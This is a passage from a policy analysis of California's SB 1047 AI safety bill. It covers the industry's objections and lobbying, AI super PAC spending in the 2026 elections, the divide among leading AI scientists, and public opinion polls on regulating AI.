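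Andreessen Horowitz's last set of objections concerned open-source models, which governments and outside researchers can inspect, and which let newcomers compete without paying for a huge training run. The firm argued that SB 1047 favored closed models. This was partly true, because developers who could not recall a model after release would have found it harder to comply with the ban on unreasonably risky releases. People who value openness highly can accept that the risk exists and still reasonably think the bill got this tradeoff wrong.

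Wiener's August amendments met several of the firm's demands, including those on perjury and on shutting down model copies outside a developer's control. OpenAI did not complain about either issue in the letter it wrote six days later.

### The case for one federal rule

OpenAI's main argument was that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because expertise on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons is concentrated in federal agencies, which can also coordinate with other countries. If states competed with those agencies for a small number of experts, OpenAI argued, both state and federal oversight would get worse. It also thought that differing state laws would slow American companies in their competition with China. It was willing to leave narrower matters, such as deepfakes and biased hiring software, to the states.

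Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models only to object that California would be in charge of them. OpenAI wanted a different government to act. No amendment to the bill could have met that objection, so OpenAI's opposition does not fit the bill-quality reading.

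The argument is reasonable as a view of who should regulate AI, but it depended on Congress acting soon. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that Congress was not willing to pass meaningful rules, and that if it ever did, it could override California's. Events have so far supported their view of Congress. OpenAI had pointed to President Joe Biden's executive order on AI as evidence of federal progress, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. More than two years after the letter, Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

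Andreessen Horowitz made a constitutional version of the same argument. It said SB 1047 would violate the Constitution by burdening commerce between US states far more than it would benefit California. In the leading recent case it cited, the Supreme Court let California keep its rules for pork sold in the state, although most of the farms they affected were elsewhere. The firm could still have won in court, but that precedent did not particularly support its argument.

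Both letters warned that developers would leave California. Saunders and Kokotajlo called this fear "contrived". They said OpenAI had made the same threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out, and that SB 1047 would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. If so, a company could escape the bill only by giving up its Californian customers. Andreessen Horowitz read the bill as allowing a developer to avoid it by moving. However, its European examples were Apple and Meta, which had withheld products from Europe, and this is easier than moving a laboratory and its staff.

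### What the industry spent

Outsiders cannot calculate exactly how much companies spent fighting SB 1047. California's lobbying reports give an organization's total spending for each quarter and list the bills it tried to influence, but they do not break down the spending by bill. New York's reports have the same limitation for the RAISE Act. A company's total can therefore include lobbying on taxes, privacy and energy, so attributing all of it to one AI bill would exaggerate what the company spent on that bill.

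According to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, some of the industry's largest companies also put millions of dollars into a last-minute campaign against SB 53. Meta and OpenAI were among the bill's most vocal opponents. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs complained that it set a precedent for states, rather than the federal government, to lead in governing AI.

Much of the industry's political money now goes into elections, usually through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculated that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. This total includes money from both sides of the argument over regulation.

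Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override US state laws, as Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

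A rival network called Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, appeared a few months later. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm in February 2026 (Janssen, 2026, *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic bars the nonprofit from spending its donation on elections, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. Even with this restriction, Anthropic's donation can indirectly help campaigns by paying for other work and freeing up other donors' money.

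AI super PACs spent $79 million on congressional races in the 2026 elections (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Their two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Sledge found that $21.3 million of that went to support or oppose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
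| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary, June 2026 | Over $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him | Bores came second |
| South Carolina, US Senate, November 2026 | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| San Francisco, US House, November 2026 | Public First's nonprofit arm reportedly added $3 million for Wiener in October | Wiener won |

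The sums for Bores's race are Stan's, and they come to slightly more than Sledge's total.

### The campaigns of Bores and Wiener

Leading the Future announced in November 2025, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, that it would target Bores. Alyssa Cass, a strategist who worked with his campaign, told Janssen that the network wanted Congress to see that "the cost of trying to regulate the AI oligarchs is complete political destruction". A spokesperson for Leading the Future said that Anthropic and its allies had started the spending war, and called any claim that the network opposed regulation "flat wrong".

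Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the industry can punish a legislator for regulating AI. His supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Micah Lasher, who beat him, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not have to choose between Bores and an opponent of regulation. Bores may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, or because voters disliked so much technology money on either side.

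Wiener ran for the San Francisco congressional seat that Pelosi was giving up. Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed his opponent, city supervisor Connie Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5% when Chan conceded (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

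Wiener's own campaign also raised $5.7 million, more than twice as much as Chan's, according to *The Astroturf Network's Choice*, a critical article by The Phoenix Project, a local advocacy group. That total excludes the $3 million from Public First's nonprofit arm, described in Zhou's *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (2026). His victory shows that sponsoring SB 1047 did not end his career, even in a city where many AI companies are based, but voters may have chosen him for other reasons.

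### Did the pressure cause the veto?

Leading the Future did not exist until almost a year after the veto, so Newsom cannot have been reacting to its spending. He had publicly warned against overregulating AI in May 2024, three months before OpenAI and the members of Congress sent their letters, so the letters did not create his doubts, although they may have strengthened them. Lobbyists may have reached him before May, and if he already agreed with them, it would be hard to tell their influence from his own opinions.

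Evidence about access is also inconclusive. If Newsom meant his remark about the last person on the call, opponents who could get him on the phone had an advantage. But supporters had famous allies too, including more than 100 Hollywood figures, among them Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, who publicly backed the bill the week before the veto, Brice reported. California's lobbying reports do not list calls or meetings, so they cannot show who spoke to Newsom last.

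Newsom's veto message shows little sign that he was following the industry's arguments. OpenAI mainly argued that California should leave frontier models to the federal government, a view Newsom explicitly rejected in the message. Andreessen Horowitz had concentrated on start-ups, liability, shutdowns and open-source models, none of which were among his main criticisms. But he shared the opponents' general worry about California's lead in AI, so he may have feared losing the industry even if he dismissed most of its lobbyists' arguments.

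The comparison with SB 53 is more informative because OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed both bills, yet Newsom signed SB 53. Their opposition was therefore not enough to cause a veto, but it may have been necessary, since Newsom might have signed SB 1047 if the industry had accepted it. The comparison cannot settle this, because SB 53 also lacked the legal duty in SB 1047 that the companies had most reason to fear.

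Heavily funded campaigns often lose. Super PACs funded by the cryptocurrency industry, whose methods Leading the Future copied, spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the US Senate in 2026, but he won, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The industry had claimed credit when Brown lost in 2024. It opposed him both times, so the political mood more likely explains the different results. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

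These groups can make themselves look more powerful by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, boasted of a success rate of about 92%, but White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Elections are an imperfect comparison for the veto, though, because a super PAC has to persuade thousands of voters, many of whom distrust the industry, while a lobbyist has to persuade one governor. The election results show that AI money does not reliably sway the public, but they are weak evidence about whether a warning that companies might leave can sway an official who would be blamed if they did.

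Industry opposition probably contributed to the veto, but nobody has shown that Newsom would have signed the bill without it. Its likely role gives the blockage reading some support. It does not make the unwillingness reading much less plausible, because an official who gives up a safety law when companies threaten to leave is also unwilling to risk losing them to restrain AI.

### Weaker bills and missing bills

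The industry has been more successful at weakening bills than at stopping them. SB 1047 is the clearest case, because Anthropic listed in writing the changes it wanted and the legislature then made many of them. Anthropic was willing to bargain, and it has a better claim to have shaped the text than the companies that only opposed the bill.

SB 53 seems to have followed the same pattern. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill, which lost provisions on safety and liability. In New York, the RAISE Act's sponsors had wanted fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Janssen reports that they cut these to $1 million and $3 million to bring the act closer to California's law. This suggests that a concession in one US state can spread to another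 without companies having to win the same argument again. But Hochul also wanted to match California, so the industry was not solely responsible for the lower fines.

A weakened law can matter as much as a veto. If companies persuade legislators to remove a legal duty to prevent harm, they have avoided most of what they objected to, even though the public record still lists a new AI safety law.

Deterring legislators from introducing a bill would leave even less evidence. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push for state AI rules as one aim of the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. The super PACs could succeed without winning many races, because a legislator who expects to face millions of dollars in attack ads may decide to work on something else. White thinks much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress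 comes from such fear.

So far, the fear has not kept strong bills out of Congress. Members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which goes further than SB 1047, one month after Bores lost his primary. Leading the Future also cannot explain why Wiener dropped the legal duty to prevent harm from his 2025 bill, because he did so before the network existed. Newsom's veto is a more obvious explanation.

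The threat may also have become weaker. When Sledge analyzed the records in late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and he attributed their caution to public anger about AI. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of his analysis, reports that Leading the Future still had $34 million at that point. It had just over $20 million at the end of the campaign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Bores told Sledge that the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If other legislators agree with him, they may decide that an attack from the industry would do more good than harm.

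## The public split among AI scientists

The companies that SB 1047 covered had an obvious reason to oppose it, but leading AI scientists were divided. Some opposed the bill, while others called it the least a government should do. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were its best-known supporters in the field, and Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng were its best-known opponents. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, so even the small group of people who had founded modern AI disagreed about the bill.

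### The letters and articles

Ng objected early, complaining in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) that the bill might make developers liable if someone else used their model to cause $500 million in damage, which he said no developer could be sure of preventing.

On August 6, Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* that the bill would punish developers for misuse they could not predict, "shackle" open-source software and "cripple" academic research. She also complained that it did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

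The next day three AI scientists and a law professor, Lawrence Lessig, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill "remarkably light-touch" for the size of the risk. They pointed out that companies would assess their own models and would not need permission to release them.

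That same week, researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford, and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which also opposed the bill, quoted their view that it would do broad damage for "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits" (CalChamber, 2024).

Bengio answered Li on August 15 in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). He wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", though he also hoped for further amendments. Ng still opposed the bill after the August amendments. In *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), which TIME published the day after the Assembly vote, he granted that some changes had made the bill "less bad" but called its enactment a "grave mistake".

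LeCun spoke out again in September, a day after Hinton endorsed the letter from employees of AI companies. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, LeCun said that many supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, because they were inexperienced and overestimated their employers' lead.

### Commercial interests

Li's article did not mention that she had founded an AI start-up, World Labs, which Brice reported had raised $230 million by the time of the veto. Garrison Lovely pointed out in Jacobin that the start-up's investors included Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's main opponents. Another investor was Radical Ventures, a fund where Li was a partner, according to TechYes. The bill would probably not have covered World Labs at first, since a single $100 million training run would have used more than 40% of the money it had raised. But a start-up can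 benefit from powerful open models that other companies pay to train.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, but when he signed a letter asking for a veto, he did so as a professor at New York University. Ng ran an investment fund and chaired two companies, and TIME listed these roles below his article. Martin Casado, an Andreessen Horowitz partner who campaigned against the bill, told Fortune (2024) after the veto that as a venture capitalist "clearly I've got a bias".

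Opponents also raised conflicts of interest among the bill's supporters. Alexander reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave up his equity in an AI company after critics said he could profit from the bill. Wiener's office helped place Bengio's article, which shows that Bengio was working with the bill's sponsor but is not a financial interest. Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI risks.

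These interests are a good reason to check the scientists' claims, many of which can be compared with the text of the bill. But the interests are a poor guide to who was right, since LeCun had long thought that fears of catastrophe were premature.

### Scientific and political disagreements

The scientists disagreed about four things, and research could settle only part of each.

| Subject | What research could show | What people would still have to decide |
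|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | How likely it is, and how soon | How much risk justifies a law |
| Models or uses | Whether developers can foresee and prevent misuse | Who should pay for the harm |
| Open models and universities | Which releases the bill would stop, and how dangerous those models are | How much openness to give up for safety |
| Safety testing | How often tests miss a dangerous ability | Whether to require imperfect tests |

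### How likely was a catastrophe, and how soon?

Bengio and colleagues wrote that the exact nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but that some catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades". LeCun expected slower progress.

In a letter to the Speaker of the Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats who opposed the bill cited a 2023 paper to argue that the danger was exaggerated. The paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, examined skills that seem to appear suddenly as models grow. It argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests, which can make a score shoot up even when the underlying skill improves steadily. For example, a model adding large numbers might get credit only if all ten digits of the answer are right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, it will succeed about 0.1% of the time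 (0.5 to the tenth power). At 90% per digit it succeeds about 35% of the time, and at 99% about 90% of the time.

This is a good reason to think researchers can predict progress better than the sudden jumps suggest. But it is little reason to relax, because many dangerous tasks also require every step to be right, so a model could still go from useless to useful quite quickly.

The professors' letter predicted that rejecting the bill would look like an even clearer mistake "within a year", once more capable models appeared. Within nine months, OpenAI and Anthropic had issued the warnings that the California expert report later cited. No catastrophe had occurred, and nobody can say that SB 1047 would have prevented one. But the supporters were closer to the truth than LeCun about the speed of progress.

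Even if everyone had agreed about the risk, they could have disagreed about the bill. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that killed 10,000 people, and that the bill would have cut this to 0.9%, saving ten lives on average. Computer scientists have no special authority on whether saving those lives is worth some lost research and higher costs.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, supported the bill even though he is one of the best-known skeptics about the abilities of large language models. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter to Li, he objected that her article did not match what the bill required and offered too little as an alternative.

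### Should the law regulate models or uses?

Ng compared AI models to electric motors, which people can put in a blender or a guided bomb. He thought it made more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, because no motor manufacturer can guarantee that its customers will never build a bomb.

About 80 academics answered this argument in a longer letter, *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). They asked what the "application" is when a criminal uses a model to cause massive damage. They argued that someone will bear the cost of that damage, and that it should be whoever was best placed to prevent it rather than the victims.

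The motor comparison fits poorly when a company runs a model on its own computers, because the company can watch for dangerous requests and cut off users. It fits open-weight models better, because their developers lose control on release, as a motor manufacturer does at the sale. But even these developers can test a model beforehand, and the bill asked them for reasonable care, which is much less than a guarantee. Ng was right that developers cannot foresee everything. Whether they should pay for harms they could have foreseen is a question about fairness and incentives.

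### Open models and universities

Li argued that a mandatory "kill switch" would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because programmers would fear that someone might delete the models they were building on. But the shutdown requirement did not cover downloaded copies, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told the open-source community that it could "rest easy".

Li acknowledged that universities' own models were too small for the bill to cover, but she worried that it would cover them if public funding grew. For that to happen, a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on one model. She also called for more public investment in AI, and the bill offered a little. Brookings noted that it included a plan for a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups.

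Her indirect argument is better. Most universities cannot train large models, so they study the ones that companies such as Meta give away. If the bill had made Meta more cautious, academics would have lost access to the best open models even though the law didn't apply to them. LeCun warned that "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die" (The Nation, 2024), and he expected academic research on large models to end too. Ng added that researchers use open models to find and fix safety problems, so having fewer open models could make AI less safe.

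Supporters did not deny that the bill might discourage some releases. Russell and colleagues, many of whom worked with open models every day, wrote that making developers think harder "would not be a bad thing". Bengio called himself a lifelong supporter of open source, but pointed to an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. The model's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could recall it once it was released.

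Research can narrow this disagreement by measuring how much an open model adds to what criminals can already do. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open models at that time and recommended monitoring them instead. The report was evidence against strict rules for existing models, but SB 1047 applied only to models larger than any then available, and the report could offer little more than a forecast about those.

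### Was safety testing ready to be a legal requirement?

The University of California researchers complained about "the unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment", and Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy. On this view, a law would force companies to spend money on tests that might not measure anything important.

Russell and colleagues disagreed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers had already promised to define intolerable risks and to check whether their models came close to them. The academics supported these promises but thought developers should be required to keep them. They also argued that the bill could adapt as the science improved, because it required reasonable care and did not prescribe particular tests.

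Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, thought this flexibility would backfire. In a comment on the veto letter's website, he predicted that companies unsure what a court would consider reasonable would copy one another, making new approaches to safety legally risky. The bill's drafters had tried to avoid this by making comparisons with other companies relevant but not decisive, though cautious lawyers might still have advised copying.

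Safety tests are more useful for finding danger than for ruling it out. If testers get a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious, they have learned something important even if their methods are crude. If they fail, the model may be harmless, or they may not have asked the right way. An immature science is therefore a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to test at all. The opponents rarely made this distinction.

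### Did the split give Newsom cover?

Newsom knew that experts disagreed about the bill. He had watched two of them argue about it backstage, according to the Los Angeles Times, which did not name them.

The Governor of California had closer ties to the bill's opponents. When he announced the expert group, he named Li first and described the work as building on a partnership that began after a 2023 executive order. None of the group's three leaders had signed the academics' letter supporting the bill.

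Li also influenced politicians whose opinions mattered to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with her in opposing the bill, according to Fortune (2024). After the veto, Ng thanked Li and her Stanford institute, "who connected with politicians", in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. Ng may have been generous with credit because he was celebrating, but he was close enough to the campaign to know who had taken part.

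In his veto message, Newsom praised federal efforts "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and CalChamber's summary of Lofgren's August 7 letter contains the same phrase. Newsom's staff may have borrowed it from her, or both may have used a stock expression. If they borrowed it, a member of Congress may have done more than any scientist to bring the governor the argument about immature science.

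The split seems to have made the veto easier, but it may not have caused it. Newsom could just as easily have signed the bill and quoted Hinton and Bengio. The split makes the veto weaker evidence that governments are unwilling to restrain AI, because a governor who rejects the advice of a united scientific field shows more reluctance to act than one who chooses between two camps. This is only partly reassuring, since experts may be just as divided about the next dangerous system, and a reluctant official could use their disagreement in the same way.

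### What other AI researchers thought

The views of famous researchers are a poor guide to what most AI researchers believed. Two of the three Turing Award winners supported the bill, but if researchers had been evenly divided, three picked at random would still have produced a majority in favor half the time. The three were also not a random sample, because people who sign letters usually have stronger opinions than their colleagues, and organizers tend to ask people they expect to agree.

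Longer lists of names have the same problem. *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) listed 228 signatories, but at least four people appear twice, and a large share were company founders, executives and investors. The academics who signed a letter supporting the bill included philosophers, lawyers and many doctoral students. Both letters had Berkeley computer scientists among their signatories.

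Surveys give a better picture, although neither survey below covered SB 1047. The Pew Research Center questioned 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024, around the time of the veto. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 56% were more concerned that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried respondents also tended to be the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety.

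*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest of these surveys on the size of the risk, covered 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. These answers predate several generations of models, but they still make it hard to dismiss Hinton and Bengio as a fringe or to claim that the field agreed with them.

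The surveys suggest that only a minority of American experts shared the opponents' general view that too much regulation was a greater danger than too little. They do not show that most researchers supported SB 1047, since someone can want more regulation and still dislike a particular bill.

### Later bills

The two camps came closer together in 2025, when Li helped to lead the expert group and Bengio reviewed its report, though reviewing it did not mean endorsing it. Li had criticized SB 1047 but now recommended much of what SB 53 contained, and Senator Scott Wiener's office linked the new bill to the group's work. Ng's newsletter had greeted the veto with "We won!", but its article *California Reframes AI Regulations* calmly described the group's principles as an attempt to balance innovation with careful governance.

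Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig also supported a milder California bill, SB 813, which would have set up voluntary safety testing. They and other experts called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet" in the *Open Letter* from Fathom, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill. *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*, a news summary on the California State Senate website of the bill's author, reported that some opponents of the previous year's wider bill now supported this one.

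The supporters of SB 1047 did not lower their ambitions, though. Hinton and Bengio also backed New York's RAISE Act while it still contained a legal duty to prevent harm. In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it.

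The split therefore narrowed mainly over disclosure and voluntary testing, the measures that restrict developers least. The 2026 proposals for emergency shutdowns and limits on recursive self-improvement go well beyond anything Li and Bengio agreed on in 2025, and beyond SB 1047. Scientists who accept transparency laws could easily split again over these proposals.

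## What opinion polls show about public demand for limits

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 both paid for polls to show that voters agreed with them. Reported support in California ranged from 28% to 77%, mainly because the pollsters described the bill differently. More recent polls on AI in general have produced much more consistent results.

### The rival polls of 2024

Two of the bill's co-sponsors commissioned polls. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety paid for David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), according to The American Prospect. Economic Security Project Action hired YouGov to survey voters across the country for its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, paid for the poll reported in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024).

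The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stricter regulation, polled Californians repeatedly. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) came first, in July. Its *Poll*, in early August, covered Anthropic's proposed amendments. AIPI agreed on the wording of its September poll, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it*, with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill.

| Dates in 2024 | Source | Sample | Support | Oppose |
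|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 18–22 | David Binder Research | 800 likely California voters | 77% | Not reported |
| July 9 | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | 59% | 20% |
| August 4–5 | AIPI | 1,000 California voters | 65% | 25% |
| August 9–12 | Rosenblatt | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| September 11–13 | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | 12% |
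| September 13–14 | AIPI, with Ball | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

### How the wording moved the answers

The two co-sponsors' polls used almost the same question. Respondents read that companies would have to test their most powerful AI systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if a system could cause catastrophic harm, such as by shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons. The question describes the bill's main duty fairly, but it mentions no costs or objections, and few people will oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons.

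The Chamber's respondents read a description that sounds like a different bill. As Rosenblatt worded it, the law would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" and could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". Just before this, respondents had read that AI could create up to 11 million new jobs in California in five years.

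The claim about start-ups was misleading, given the bill's $100 million threshold. The claim about an agency had some basis, since the bill still included a Frontier Model Division when the poll took place. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener replied that the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

Supporters of SB 1047 led by 40 points in AIPI's poll of August 4–5, while opponents led by 18 in the Chamber's poll, which began four days later. Californians are very unlikely to have changed their minds that quickly about a bill most of them barely knew, so nearly all of the 58-point gap must come from differences in the questions.

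The poll AIPI designed with Ball is the best of the six, because each side could object to the other's wording. Respondents read about the bill's audits, its new board and the attorney general's power to sue. They then read an opposing argument that the bill could concentrate power by harming open-source AI, and a supporting argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Of those polled, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

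The bill's lead shrank as respondents learned more about the opposition. Respondents agreed with supporters' arguments over opponents' by 54% to 28%, but when AIPI named prominent people and groups on each side, they sided with supporters by only 48% to 33%. Democrats had been 15 points more likely than Republicans to support the bill, but after seeing the names they were only 3 points more likely to side with its supporters, perhaps because the list put Elon Musk in favor and Nancy Pelosi against. Between half and three-fifths of California voters would probably have supported SB 1047 after hearing both sides fairly presented, and between a quarter and a third would have opposed it.

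Many of these opinions were weak. In the July poll, 59% of respondents supported the bill, but only 52% wanted Newsom to sign it and 47% wanted their legislators to vote for it. The share who were unsure rose from 22% on the first question to 38% on the question about legislators.

Leaving out a "not sure" option hides this uncertainty. When YouGov made respondents choose whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, 80% chose "sign". Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, put that figure in its headline, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). But opposition rose from 12% to 20% between the two questions, a larger increase than in support. Unless people switched sides, most of those who had been unsure chose to reject the bill.

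### Slowing AI down

Polls by organizations that do not campaign on AI have found similar views about its pace. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports almost the same result from a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research center NORC. In that survey, 64% said "too fast" and 8% "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans. AP-NORC draws respondents from a randomly recruited panel, which usually represents the country better than a panel of volunteers.

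Earlier opinion seems to have been more divided. In January 2024 the polling company Verasight gave respondents one argument for speeding up AI development and one for slowing it down. In the resulting report, *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024), 47% preferred slowing down, 24% preferred speeding up and the rest took neither side. Opinion has probably shifted since, but part of the difference may come from the question, because it is easier to say AI is moving "too fast" than to choose a slowdown after reading an argument against it.

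Majorities also support a pause, at least in principle. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found 67% in favor of a pause until stronger regulations were in place and 16% against. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, reported in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers proved it safe. Verasight's question mentioned that "some experts" had proposed a pause but gave no reason to oppose one, so these figures probably resemble the co-sponsors' polls on SB 1047 more than the one Ball helped to write. According to its full title, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development "but not stop it".

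People who use AI regularly are no less willing to pause it. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that studies public attitudes toward companies, found in August that 78% of people who used AI a few times a week supported a pause. Support was lower among people who used it less, mostly because more of them were unsure. This is some evidence against the prediction in *The Closing Window* that restraint will become harder as people depend more on AI. However, only 29% of the weekly users strongly supported a pause, and dependence could still grow a great deal.

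### Testing models and blocking their release

Public support remains high for AI measures stronger than any US state has passed. In June 2026 Verasight asked 1,690 adults about rules for the most powerful systems (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). It found that 89% wanted companies to publish safety test results, 89% wanted independent reviews before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to have the authority to block a system "found to pose a risk". SB 1047 would not have given officials that authority.

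Two features of the survey probably raised these figures. The question on publishing test results had no "not sure" option (its four answers add up to 100%), and the same seems to be true of the questions on the other two rules. The phrase "found to pose a risk" also implies that somebody has already established the danger, although companies and officials would often disagree about that. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in such a disagreement, and allowed people to be unsure, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. People with an opinion still preferred the government by three to one, but its overall support was well short of 80%.

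Questions that mention a tradeoff also produce smaller majorities. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59% favored strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. The poll that AIPI and Ball designed two years earlier had similar results, 62% and 25%, but covered only California.

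### Which government should make the rules

Polls on federal preemption of state AI laws seem to conflict. In 2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on such laws, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59% of voters opposed it, and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. Common Sense Media, which advocates for children's safety online, was not neutral. But when a University of Pennsylvania poll asked in early 2026 who should lead AI regulation, 52% chose the federal government and 15% chose state governments (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

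The two results are compatible. A person can want Congress to lead and still object if it blocks state laws without passing its own rules. Common Sense Media found that 73% wanted both levels of government to regulate AI. In 2024 the Chamber's respondents preferred federal to state policies by 51% to 25%. But when AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress remained inactive, Californians preferred by 47% to 34% that their state take the lead. Supporters of preemption can accurately cite the public's preference for federal rules, but that preference is poor evidence of support for a moratorium on state laws with no federal rules to replace them.

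### Does AI decide votes?

Support is whether people favor a policy, and salience is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. Legislators care about both, because they have little reason to act on a voter's support for AI regulation if that voter chooses candidates by their views on taxes.

Most polls on SB 1047 did not measure how much the issue mattered to voters compared with other issues. David Binder Research found that 86% of voters called AI safety rules an important priority, but respondents did not have to rank them against housing, crime or health care, and people call many things important when asked about each one separately. AIPI conceded in 2024 that AI mattered less to voters than other political issues. In its July poll, 47% said a legislator's support for SB 1047 would make no difference to their vote, while 38% would be more likely to vote for that legislator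 and 16% more likely to vote against. Even these figures may overstate the bill's importance to voters, since respondents had just answered a dozen questions about it.

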